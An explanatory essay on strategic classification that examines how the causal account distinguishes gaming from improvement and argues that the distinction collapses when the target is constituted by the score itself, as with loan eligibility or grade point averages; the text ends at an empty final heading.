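# Outcomes constituted by their measure, and whether they can be gamed

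## How does the causal account tell gaming from improvement?

Schools, banks, employers and insurers use scores to make many of their decisions about people. A rule turns recorded facts about a person, such as her exam results, her income or the car she drives, into a number or a yes or no. The institution usually wants the score because it helps predict something else, such as whether a borrower will repay or a student will do well in class. That outcome is the target, which the technical literature writes as Y. The recorded facts are the features, the rule is the classifier f, and its output is the score or prediction, Ŷ.

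People who know the rule can respond to it. An applicant may study harder or pay someone to polish her résumé, and either could raise her score. People ordinarily call some of these responses gaming and others improvement, and machine learning researchers have tried to define the difference precisely. On one influential causal account, a response is improvement if it changes the target and gaming if it changes only the score. This works well when the target is repayment or learning. It is less clear how to apply the account when the target seems to consist in the measurement itself, as being eligible under a lender's current rules consists in passing them.

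### A target that no response can change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that pupils whose parents have more books at home tend to do better at school. An admissions office that learns from past data would therefore have reason to use the number of books. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the office counts them can buy books that nobody will read. The paper defines gaming as the strategic use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules and yet "give the individual an unintended advantage". It connects gaming with Goodhart's law, a maxim from financial policy that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the goal.

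They then turned the problem into a game for two players. Jury, who stands for the institution, publishes a classifier f. Contestant, who stands for the applicant, sees f and may change his features from x to Δ(x), at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes them only if he can reach an acceptable set of features at a cost of less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) equals h(x), where h is the true classification and x is Contestant's features before any change.

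Since the true classification depends only on the original features, nothing Contestant does can make him better qualified. A household that buys and reads all the books counts the same as the household with the attic. For simpler cost functions, Jury's best response is to raise the threshold by the amount that applicants can be expected to raise their scores, so deserving applicants near the threshold have to raise theirs too.

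Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, say a key assumption of the standard framework is that users' actions don't change the true outcome, which portrays users as trying to fool the classifier. They add that this assumption rarely holds in reality, because actions that change a prediction can also change the outcome.

### Equations, interventions and an applicant who weighs costs

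Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) dropped that assumption in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Hardt co-wrote both papers). They use structural causal models, which belong to a tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Such a model has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. The equations have a direction. If practice and noise produce skill, then more practice means more skill, but raising someone's skill by another route doesn't change her hours of practice.

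An intervention replaces one of the equations. To find out what would happen if a person practised ten hours a week, we replace the equation for practice with the value ten, keep the other equations and recompute whatever depends on practice. This is how the model distinguishes causes from mere correlates. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of a car insurer whose pricing rule uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Installing more safety features lowers both the predicted and the real probability of a claim. A driver who chooses another colour may get a cheaper premium without changing her real probability of a claim.

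Miller and colleagues need slightly more than this, because people already have particular features when they respond to a classifier. They ask what a person's target would have been if she had changed her features to x′, given that they were in fact x. To answer this counterfactual question, one first uses her actual features to update the assumptions about her noise terms, then changes her features to x′, and then recomputes the target.

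The account also models the person. She best-responds to the classifier, meaning that she picks the available action a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), her resulting score minus the cost of the change. (The main results require only that she come close to the maximum.) Telling gaming from improvement requires both the agent model, which predicts her action, and the causal model, which predicts how that action affects the target.

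The running example is a software company that screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions don't make the applicants more skilled. Either arrangement could produce the same correlation between contributions and skill in the company's records.

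### Score up, target still

Informally, Miller and colleagues call a response improvement when it causes a positive change in the target, and gaming when it changes the prediction but not the target. Their formal definition concerns the rule and its effect on a whole population:

I(f) = (average of Y after people respond to f) − (average of Y before)

On the causal account, f incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. The account compares I(f) to the effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment and the target as what it may change.

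Suppose a school scores applicants by f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, where x₁ is reading ability and x₂ is the number of books at home, each on some convenient scale. The school cares only about reading ability, so the target is Y = x₁. (The rule is a poor one, since the books add nothing once the school knows x₁, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Ana, an applicant, can change only her books. Adding a to x₂ raises her score by a/2 and costs her a²/2, so she maximises a/2 − a²/2 by choosing a = 0.5. Her score rises by 0.25, but Y does not change.

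Ben can instead change x₁, by working on his reading, at the same cost. His calculation is the same as Ana's, so he also stops at 0.5. His score rises by 0.25, as Ana's did, and his cost is also 0.125, but the target rises by 0.5. Ana's response is gaming and Ben's is improvement only because of the equation Y = x₁.

If every applicant is like Ana, I(f) is 0; if every applicant is like Ben, it is 0.5. Mixed populations show that the formal definition is coarser than the informal one. If 99 applicants in 100 buy books and one practises reading, I(f) is 0.005. That is above zero, so the rule counts as incentivising improvement although nearly everyone is gaming it. Oddly, the definition also classes a rule as gaming when nobody responds to it, because I(f) is then zero. Miller and colleagues offer a version for people who share the same features, I(f; x), which helps when people like Ana and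 people like Ben have different features beforehand, but it doesn't fix the case of a rule that everybody ignores. The informal version is the better guide to whether particular conduct is gaming, and under it conduct is gaming if it raised the score but not the target.

Miller and colleagues' causal definition omits two conditions that Hardt and colleagues set in 2015, that the advantage be unintended and that the method be within the rules. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, can therefore use cheating in an exam as an example of manipulation and studying for it as an example of improvement. Cheating raises the mark without changing what they call the true (hidden) label, which is all the causal test requires. The 2015 definition would exclude cheating because it breaks the rules. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually mean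 "gaming" as a reproach, and that the reproach tends to come from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, which is also the standpoint their own analysis mostly takes.

### What a designer has to know

A rule that relies on features that do not cause the target does not always invite gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the score depends only on a consequence of the target, but raising that consequence together with a cause of the target takes people less effort than raising the consequence alone. People who seek a higher score with the least effort therefore also raise the cause, which raises the target.

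So a designer cannot simply strike out the non-causal features. She could keep only the causal ones, but she would have to know which those are. The main theorem of Miller and colleagues is that designing incentives for improvement requires causal knowledge. Their argument supposes a procedure that takes any data and any cost function, and either returns a classifier with I(f) above zero or reports that none exists. We could use this procedure on a causal graph in which we know which variables are directly linked but not which way the influence runs. For each link, we treat the variable at one end as the target and set the cost function so that people can freely change the variable at the other end and nothing else. If the procedure returns a classifier, the variable people can change is a cause of the target, and if it reports that none exists, the influence runs the other way. One call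 per link is therefore enough to orient the whole graph, which observational data alone do not in general permit. Anyone who can reliably produce incentives for improvement has thus, knowingly or not, solved a problem of causal discovery.

As a shortcut, several earlier papers assumed a cost function under which actions cost more the more they improve a person's true quality, and cost nothing if they don't improve it. Building such a function from data also requires causal knowledge. In a simple linear model, one can identify the causal features just by checking the cost of moving each feature up and down by one unit.

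The proof assumes that for every causal link, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by noise that averages zero, because then no setting of X shifts the average of Y. Miller and colleagues also say that their results are "not hardness results per se". People can acquire causal knowledge, for instance by experiment. The theorem implies that designing the right incentives requires this knowledge, and failed incentive schemes suggest that people often lack it. Miller and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that employers' rewards for punctuality do not raise productivity, although one might expect them to.

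### The target's own equation

The causal account assumes two separate equations. The first computes the score from the features, and the institution writes it and can change it at will. The second determines the target from its causes and does not include the classifier f, so the classifier can affect the target only through how people respond to it. If the school in the example stopped counting books, Ana and Ben would behave differently, but Y = x₁ would still hold.

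Recent work has relaxed many parts of the 2020 framework but kept this one. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, model a loan applicant whose repayment depends on causal features, such as income, and on an unobserved factor, such as socioeconomic status. Education may predict repayment only because it shares that hidden cause. The bank's classifier is a separate function. After the applicant responds to it, Góis and colleagues recompute her outcome from her new features and unchanged hidden factor, then compare it with the new prediction. One of their theorems depends on this comparison. If the hidden factor makes outcomes uncertain only within a limited range of the causal features, and applicants have the means to move out of that range, then some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors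 after people respond. This classifier is overly demanding, so people it would have wrongly rejected improve until it rightly accepts them. Its decisions can be right or wrong because the model defines repayment independently of the classifier.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, do not even divide features into causal and non-causal, arguing that the knowledge needed to do so is often unavailable. In their model, a person's chance of a good outcome is a fixed function of her current features. A different classifier would lead people to change their features differently, but it would not change the function. Kühne and colleagues let the driver change features of the car but not act directly on Y. In all three models, given the values of the target's causes, the chance of a good outcome does not depend on which classifier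 the institution deploys, or on whether it deploys one at all.

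## When is an outcome constituted by its measure?

Loan eligibility does not fit these models. If a bank raises its minimum income from $30,000 to $40,000, an applicant who earns $35,000 stops being eligible as soon as the new rule takes effect, even though her income and her ability to repay have not changed.

A working test is to hold everything about the person fixed and change only the measuring procedure. The measure constitutes the outcome if this changes the outcome itself. If it changes only our estimate, the outcome is separate from the procedure, which may capture it well or badly.

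Most familiar measurements are of something that exists separately from the measure. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) explain that measurement theory distinguishes a measuring procedure from the construct, the thing we want to measure. Temperature is a construct we measure with a thermometer, and mathematical ability is one we measure with a maths exam. If a nurse swaps a good thermometer for a faulty one, the reading may rise by two degrees while the patient's temperature stays the same. Similarly, a harder exam lowers a pupil's mark without making her worse at maths.

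The test compares an outcome with a particular procedure, and the answer may differ for another procedure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict how likely each student is to graduate and give extra help to those with poor chances. Replacing a district's predictive model doesn't change whether a given transcript meets the graduation requirements, but raising the number of credits required can. The requirements therefore constitute graduation, and the predictive score doesn't.

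### Formulas, authorities and judges

A measure can constitute an outcome in at least three ways. One is as an index, a quantity that a formula yields when applied to recorded items. A grade point average is an index. If a school starts to give honours courses extra weight, a student's average may rise from 3.4 to 3.6 even though her grades are the same. A clerk can still miscalculate the average, but we need only the grades and the formula to correct the mistake, and no other fact about the student could show that the corrected figure is wrong.

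Eligibility and graduation are conferred statuses, which people have because an authorised body grants them. The body may do this through a general rule, as the bank does, or case by case, as a medical board does when it licenses a surgeon. Someone who disputes a status has to ask whether the body had the authority and what it decided. (A body with the last word may still misapply its own rule, which is a separate problem.)

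To have a response-dependent property is to produce a certain response in certain judges, who need neither a formula nor any authority. Being rated helpful is one example. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) count subjective human annotations, such as the perceived toxicity of online comments, among the things that predictive models can target. The same comment may seem toxic to one group of readers and harmless to another. If the target is simply how the site's current reviewers respond, replacing the reviewers can change the outcome.

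Suppose we define a comment's toxicity by how informed, unhurried readers would respond to it. Being informed and unhurried are the reference conditions, and the target is unclear until someone states them. Replacing these readers with bored, hurried ones gives us worse evidence of the comment's toxicity but doesn't change how toxic it is. Similarly, retraining a model that predicts the readers' ratings may change its predictions but doesn't change the ratings.

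### Poor proxies and self-fulfilling predictions

A hidden trait with a poor proxy can look like a constituted outcome, because only the proxy is on record. Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the unobserved outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for the observed stand-in that the model predicts. In healthcare, Y* might be a patient's medical need and Y the cost of her care. Since the database contains costs but not need, a project team can easily start to talk as if cost were the target. The working test shows that need is not constituted by its measure, because if the team switches from costs to the number of diagnoses, it may rank patients differently, but each patient's need stays the same.

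The gap can remain even when the records are accurate. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues tried to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Their data recorded which patients had died, and Tal sees no reason to think the deaths were miscounted. Yet one algorithm inferred from these data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors had probably treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died.

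According to Tal, the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under the care that patients actually received. The rule was correct if the target was simply recorded mortality. But a hospital that followed it would have given asthmatic patients lower priority for admission, and the doctors could explain why that would be a mistake. When the people who use a measure can explain how it goes wrong in a particular case, they usually have a target that the measure doesn't constitute.

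Outcomes that a decision causes are easier to mistake for constituted ones. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that judges an applicant to be at high risk of default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Here a different scoring procedure could have led to a different outcome for the same applicant, so someone who applied the working test carelessly would conclude that the score constitutes default.

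If we hold everything about the applicant fixed, including the interest rate she pays and the money she has left each month, changing her score makes no difference to whether she defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could handle this effect by predicting default conditional on the interest rate. In a structural causal model, the rate would become one more cause of default, and the classifier would again not appear in the equation for default. We can't do the same for eligibility, because there is no step between failing the bank's rule and being ineligible that we could hold fixed.

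Perdomo and colleagues also give a mathematical example, which shows how a prediction can influence an outcome and still be wrong about it. They imagine a biased coin with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecaster chooses a number θ and predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the prediction's own influence. Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and consider a coin with X = 1. Without any influence from the prediction, the chance of heads would be 0.7. But a forecaster who announces 0.7 thereby raises the chance to 0.74. If she updates her prediction to 0.74, the chance becomes 0.748. Further updates bring both numbers towards 0.75, where they agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when, as here, it is the best model for the data that result from using it.

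A prediction can cause an outcome, however strongly, without constituting it. Before the forecaster reaches 0.75, her prediction is too low, and anyone can discover this by tossing the coin often enough. Even at 0.75, the coin lands tails one time in four. Similarly, if the bank's predictions of default were so influential that they always came true, borrowers would still default by missing payments.

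### What happens when someone changes an indicator

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, offers another way to tell these cases apart. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2017) contrasts reflective models, in which a trait causes the indicators, with formative models, in which the indicators make up the construct.

His example of a reflective model is a questionnaire about dominance, with items such as "I would make a good military leader". Dominant people are more inclined to agree with these items than submissive people are. In a simple version of the model, each answer has its own equation:

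answer = λ × dominance + error

where λ is a number for how strongly the item responds to the trait. His example of a formative model is socioeconomic status, which researchers often work out from income, education and neighbourhood. Here the equation runs the other way:

status = γ₁ × income + γ₂ × education + γ₃ × neighbourhood + residual

where the γs are weights. A pay rise increases a person's status, as Borsboom points out, but an increase in status doesn't bring about the pay rise.

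Intervening on an indicator changes the outcome in the formative model but not in the reflective one. If a coach persuades a timid man to tick "strongly agree" next to the item about military leadership, this replaces the equation for his answer but leaves his dominance unchanged. His total on the questionnaire rises, but he is as timid as before. Ana's extra books likewise raised her admissions score without changing what it was meant to measure. In the formative model, if income has a weight of 0.5 in status, raising a woman's income by one unit raises her status by 0.5.

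It isn't always obvious which model is right. Borsboom raises the case of mental disorders and their diagnostic criteria in the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatry, and says that the question of where to draw the line has been neglected. If depression is a condition that causes insomnia, a sleeping pill may remove the insomnia without affecting the depression. If depression consists in having enough of the symptoms on a list, the same pill could end a patient's depression by taking her below the threshold. Doctors can use the same checklist on either view, so we can't tell from the checklist which is correct.

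A formative model doesn't guarantee a constituted outcome either. Its diagram has arrows running from income, education and neighbourhood to status, and these look just like the arrows in a causal diagram. They may mean that income helps to cause some further condition, or only that income is one term in a sum. Which meaning applies depends largely on the residual. A researcher who sets it to zero and fixes the weights by convention has defined an index. If she leaves the residual in, she allows that two people with the same income, education and neighbourhood might differ in status, so status could include something the indicators don't capture.

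### Must something exist behind a valid test?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. The reflective direction, from attribute to result, is thus part of their definition. On this definition, an intelligence test is valid if intelligence is real and differences in intelligence cause differences in scores. Borsboom states the definition more strongly, as "if and only if", so a test that fails either condition is not valid.

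They contrast this definition with accounts that rely on correlation. In Borsboom's example, the loudness of thunder would probably correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away it is. But a device that responds to the thunder does not measure the lightning.

The causal definition of validity rules out constituted outcomes because, as Borsboom also argues, an attribute can't cause variation in the measurements that make it up. For example, a grade point average doesn't cause the grades that go into it. Borsboom doesn't see why the question of validity should arise at all when no attribute exists apart from the measurements.

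He makes a related point about error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test and we conclude that John is more intelligent. That conclusion can be wrong only if John and Jane each have a true level of intelligence. When we compare their grade point averages, we can be wrong only if the grades on file or the arithmetic are wrong.

Many validity theorists reject this definition. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whom Borsboom criticises at length, treated validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. On Messick's view, we can ask whether a university has good grounds for admitting students by grade point average, even if the average reflects no independent attribute. Much of this dispute is about which questions the word "validity" should cover. The causal definition helps us decide whether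 a score reflects an independent attribute. But a score that doesn't can still be a bad basis for a decision, so Messick's question is worth asking even if we don't call it a question about validity.

### If every concept were its operations

Some scientists have denied that concepts have any meaning beyond the procedures we use to apply them. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman stated the general view, called operationalism, that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations we use to measure it. If operationalism were true, the working test would give the same result for every outcome, since any change to the procedure would define a different outcome.

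The standard objection is that every new procedure would then create a new concept. Borsboom imagines an intelligence test with three questions, j, k and l. For an operationalist, j and k together measure something different from k and l together, so the three questions can't all measure a single trait. Adaptive tests, which use different questions to measure the same trait in different people, would make no sense. Likewise, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one would measure different quantities, and it would be a mistake to call either more accurate.

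This is a strong objection to operationalism about temperature or intelligence, because scientists do compare procedures and correct one by another, but it doesn't work against an index. A grade point average with extra weight for honours courses and one without it are two different quantities. A registrar may wonder which is more useful, but has no reason to wonder which is the true one. When people insist that one formula captures something better than another, as critics of journal impact factors do, they probably mean something other than the index itself. Operationalism is therefore false as a general theory, though it describes indices quite well.

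The objection also shows that the working test is ambiguous, because "the outcome" could mean the result under the old rule or the new one. The test should apply to whatever the institution currently treats as the outcome, such as eligibility under the rules in force. When the school changes its weights, the old formula still gives the student a 3.4, but the grade point average that colleges act on is now 3.6. Similarly, the applicant who earns $35,000 is still eligible under last year's rule, but she can't get a loan under the current one.

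### Targets that change kind during a project

People often settle on their target only after they have started work. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose the outcomes their models predict. The data scientists typically started with a vague concept and the data they already had, then revised the target until it was valid, predictable and simple enough to use.

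One of them wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year university students. The data scientist built a regression that predicted students' grades from their standardised test scores, and treated the difference between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. If a student's test scores predict an average of 3.5 and she has 3.1, the difference is −0.4, which suggests that she works less hard than she could.

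The project first treated work ethic as a hidden trait that presumably helps to cause good grades, whereas the difference between two grades is an index. Suppose the student deliberately answers some questions wrongly on the standardised test, so that her predicted average falls to 3.0 and the difference rises to +0.1. Her work ethic has improved if it is the index, but not if it is the trait. The data scientist's own evidence fits the trait better, because it supports the measure only if the measure could have been wrong. Students with a low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions closely matched which students stayed on and graduated.

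Another participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose a cardiovascular outcome, but switched to a measure of kidney function when the first proved hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the definition of the new outcome, and Guerdan and colleagues note that it was unclear whether the model had found a truly predictive signal. The more the inputs overlap with the definition, the closer the model comes to calculating an index instead of forecasting a patient's health. The participant accepted the overlap because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

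In a third project, a data scientist who worked on animal health wrote rules for deciding from the records which animals had a given disease, and a vet helped find the animals that the rules misclassified. This definition went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision, and the standard throughout was whether an animal actually had the disease. If a later team judged a model only by how well it reproduced the finished labels, it would be treating the rules as the standard, even in the 10% of cases that the data scientist was willing to mislabel.

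Guerdan and colleagues connect such cases with "predictive reframing", an earlier term for treating a measurement problem as a prediction problem. For example, researchers who use satellite images to measure poverty may say they are predicting poverty, then judge their model by how well it matches an existing measurement. The interviews partly support this criticism. Several participants had strict cut-offs for predictive accuracy but were flexible about validity. They did care about validity, however, and often checked it informally. The interviewers recruited all fifteen participants through their own professional networks, so the study can't show how often targets change kind, but it includes clear cases in which a target kept its name while the thing being predicted changed.

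A target's name is therefore a poor guide to its kind. The table below applies the working test to six everyday targets and shows which procedure changes for each.

| Target | Procedure that changes | Effect on the target itself | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ability | The reading exam | None; only the mark changes | Hidden trait with a proxy |
| Need for medical care | The records that stand in for need | None; only the estimate changes | Hidden trait with a proxy |
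| Default on a loan | The credit score | None, unless the lender acts on the score, for instance by raising the interest rate | Outcome that the decision can cause |
| Grade point average | The weights in the formula | Can change at once, with the same grades | Index |
| Eligibility for a loan | The lender's rule | Changes at once for applicants who pass one rule and fail the other | Conferred status |
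| Being rated helpful by a website's reviewers | Who the reviewers are | Changes if the new reviewers respond differently | Response-dependent property |

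## What happens to the causal test when the target is the score itself?

A lender may care only about whether applicants are eligible under its current rules. If it publishes those rules, applicants respond to the same rules that constitute its target, so the score and the target are identical. Miller and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their 2020 definitions are precise enough to apply to it. The following result is derived from those definitions and is not a published theorem. Under fairly mild conditions, every rule that people spend effort responding to incentivises improvement, and nobody can game it.

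### A target that cannot fall

To make the target identical with the score, we set Y := f(X), which replaces the target's own equation with the classifier. A person with features x still picks the action a* that maximises her score minus her cost, f(x + a) − c(a; x). She could also do nothing, which would leave her with f(x) at no cost. Her best response must be at least as good for her as that:

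f(x + a*) − c(a*; x) ≥ f(x)

Moving the cost to the other side gives

f(x + a*) − f(x) ≥ c(a*; x)

The left-hand side is the rise in her score, which is now also the rise in the target. The target therefore rises by at least the cost of her response, and since costs are never negative, it never falls.

Averaging over everyone shows that I(f) is at least as large as the average cost people incur, so it is above zero whenever some share of them incur a cost to respond, whatever the response is. The informal definition fails more directly, because for a response to be gaming, f(x + a*) would now have to be both greater than f(x) and not greater than f(x).

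Ana's extra books counted as gaming when the school's target was reading ability. If the target is the score, she has improved by 0.25, which is more than the 0.125 she paid. Ben, who worked on his reading, has also improved by 0.25. I(f) is 0.25 whether the applicants are all like Ana, all like Ben, or any mixture of the two.

Even harmful responses can count as improvement. In Miller and colleagues' counterexample, the score depends only on a consequence of the target. Suppose the target is skill, its cause is practice, and the score is the number of contributions to open-source projects. The cost function has a term C₁₂ that is positive if it is harder to raise practice and contributions together than separately. The best response changes practice by −C₁₂, so practice falls when C₁₂ is positive, and it raises contributions by C₁₁, another term in the cost function, which is always positive.

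The counterexample needs a negative C₁₂, but C₁₂ may be positive, because applicants may have only the same evenings for practice and contributions. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and C₁₁ is 1, applicants raise contributions by one unit and cut practice by half a unit. Skill falls by 0.5, so the rule incentivises gaming if skill is the target. If the company says its target is the score, the same rule incentivises an improvement of 1.

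### The conditions

The result assumes that people can stay where they are at no cost. Miller and colleagues require only that costs not be negative, so staying put could still have a cost. Suppose a driver can keep her safety rating only by taking an annual course that costs her 1. Skipping it costs 0.2 in paperwork and lowers her rating by 0.5. She skips it and lets her rating fall, because losing 0.7 in total is better than losing 1.

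The result also requires that a change in one feature leave the other features the rule uses unchanged. In the 2020 causal model, changing one feature can change others, but the agent model assumes that a person chooses as if the others stayed fixed. Suppose a lender's score is half income and half punctuality with bills, each on a convenient scale. A woman takes extra shifts that raise her income by 0.5, at a cost of 0.125, and expects her score to rise by 0.25. The shifts leave her so tired that her punctuality falls by 1, and her score falls by 0.25. She would have refused the shifts if she had foreseen this, so the result still holds for people who account for such side effects.

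People must also make choices that leave them at least as well off as ignoring the rule would. The main theorems of Miller and colleagues allow people to settle for a fraction of the best result. If that fraction is one half, and an applicant with a score of 1 could have reached 1.2 after costs, a response that leaves her with 0.6 is allowed, even though she may have incurred costs to get a lower score.

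These exceptions all concern the formal definition, and none of them makes gaming possible. When the driver's rating falls, the target falls by the same amount. No response can raise the score without changing the target, whether or not the conditions hold.

An applicant who has become eligible has improved her eligibility, but a positive I(f) now shows only that somebody made the effort to respond. The lender also no longer needs causal knowledge to incentivise improvement, since any rule that people find worth responding to will do. This doesn't refute Miller and colleagues' theorem that such knowledge is necessary, because their designer starts with data on people's features and targets and then looks for a classifier. When the target is the classifier's own output, the data can't include it until the designer has chosen the classifier.

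### Ranks fail in the opposite way

Suppose a teacher ranks three pupils by reading ability and gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The pupil in third place practises until she overtakes the other two. She gains two points and they lose one each, so the average is 2 before and after. I(f) is therefore 0, which means that the ranking incentivises gaming under the formal definition. I(f) would also be 0 if all three pupils doubled their reading ability, or if one of them bribed the teacher. The same goes for admission to a school with 100 places and 400 applicants, because a quarter of them get in whatever the applicants do.

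The problem remains when we look at individuals. The pupil who practised has improved by two points, but the other two have got worse without doing anything differently. The 2020 model can't represent this because its classifier computes each person's score from that person's features alone, while a rank depends on everyone's features.

For the same reason, the guarantee that the target rises when people give something up to move doesn't carry over to ranks. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one place, which is worth 1 to each of them, and a coin toss settles ties. Each can give up 0.3 to raise their mark by a point. If only one does so, that applicant gets the place and is left with 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 expected from the coin toss. If one raises their mark, the other has to do the same or lose the place for certain. So both raise their marks and tie again, each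 with the same chance of the place as before but 0.3 worse off.

Researchers who discuss the gaming of ranks usually have in mind some quality that the ranking is supposed to track. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) study markets that use a performance metric to allocate opportunities, and investigate when making the metric harder to game reduces gaming. The answer depends on whether a good evaluation gets people a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, or a position, such as one of a fixed number of seats. With prices, making the metric harder, but not impossible, to game increases gaming if gameable variation dominates the metric, because the market's reliance on the metric rises faster than the metric's exposure to gaming falls. With positions, making the metric harder to game always reduces average gaming.

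A toy calculation (not theirs) shows how this can happen. Let the metric be a person's quality plus k times a trait that she can fake, with the two independent and equally variable across people. An employer who uses the metric to predict quality should pay 1/(1 + k²) for each extra point. Faking one more unit of the trait adds k points, so it earns k/(1 + k²). If the employer instead fills fixed seats in order of the metric, trusting it more doesn't change the order. The benefit of faking that unit then depends on how far k points move a person relative to the spread of the scores, which is k/√(1 + k²) standard deviations.

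| Weight of the gameable trait (k) | Pay for each point | Pay for one unit of gaming | Standing gained from one unit of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

As k falls from 3 to 1, gaming earns more under prices and less under positions. Gans and Kominers also work out when gaming improves the sorting of people instead of worsening it, and when a perfect metric would not be the best one for sorting them. They can raise these questions because their metric and people's quality are separate variables. If position itself is the target, I(f) is 0 in every row of the table, including the last, where nobody has any reason to game.

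*CHASE* (2026) simulates collections of documents for which ranking is the only target, and compares the results with independent judgements of quality. Over twenty rounds, the features that go with a high rank became less closely associated with quality in all six domains. The association fell by between 0.018 (books) and 0.107 (web pages) but stayed positive throughout. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The drift was detectable only because the simulation had a measure of quality independent of the ranking.

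People can also change a ranking by changing who is in it. AI arenas rank generative models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) are concerned that a producer can enter many variants of essentially one model and benefit from the noise in users' preferences. If ten entries were equally good and only luck separated them, a producer with nine of them would hold the top place nine times in ten. Hays and colleagues describe the improvement in rank as artificial, which makes sense because people use arenas to compare how well models perform. In the 2020 model, a person can change her features but can't enter more than once.

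### Variables that nobody can set apart

The collapse has a more basic cause than the choice of formula. Interventions make sense only if the variables in a causal model could, in principle, take their values independently of one another. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation is based on interventions, calls this condition independent fixability.

Reading ability and an admissions score meet the requirement, because we can describe an intervention that would produce each of the four combinations of good or poor reading and a high or low score. For example, a clerk could type a high score into a poor reader's file. If the target is eligibility under a lender's rule and the score is the verdict of the same rule, two of the four combinations are impossible, because nobody can pass the rule and be ineligible, or fail it and be eligible. A hacker could make the lender's computer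 display a pass for someone who fails the rule, but the verdict would still be a fail and the person would still be ineligible.

The causal definition of gaming describes one of these combinations, in which the score has moved but the target has not. When that combination is impossible, no experiment could show whether it has occurred, however much data the lender collects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers often mistake constitutive relations for causal ones. A causal relation holds between separate things and unfolds over time, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation makes something the kind of thing it is. For example, August is a summer month in the northern hemisphere by definition, so the fact that it is August doesn't cause it to be summer. The two relations are easy to confuse because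 both can answer a "why" question.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are mainly concerned with models of discrimination. They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with more competition for places. Causal diagrams of the case have an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that drawing this arrow assumes sex is a trait that would keep its meaning even if its connections with departments and careers were quite different. In their view, those connections are part of what sex is as a social status, so an intervention can't remove one and leave the rest as it was.

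Their distinction between causing and constituting is useful for scores whether or not they are right about sex. A woman's eligibility for a loan can be explained in two ways. Her promotion in May caused it by raising her income, and her earning more than $40,000 constitutes it, because that is what the rule requires. Once we define the target as the score, Y := f(X), the arrows from her features to the target are constitutive.

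Scores are also a clearer case than their example of Catholicism. They accept that an individual can be Catholic and reject papal infallibility, and say the problem lies in what Catholicism is as a religion. But no individual can satisfy a lender's whole rule without being eligible, so the variables can't be separated even for a single person.

### Can separate models help?

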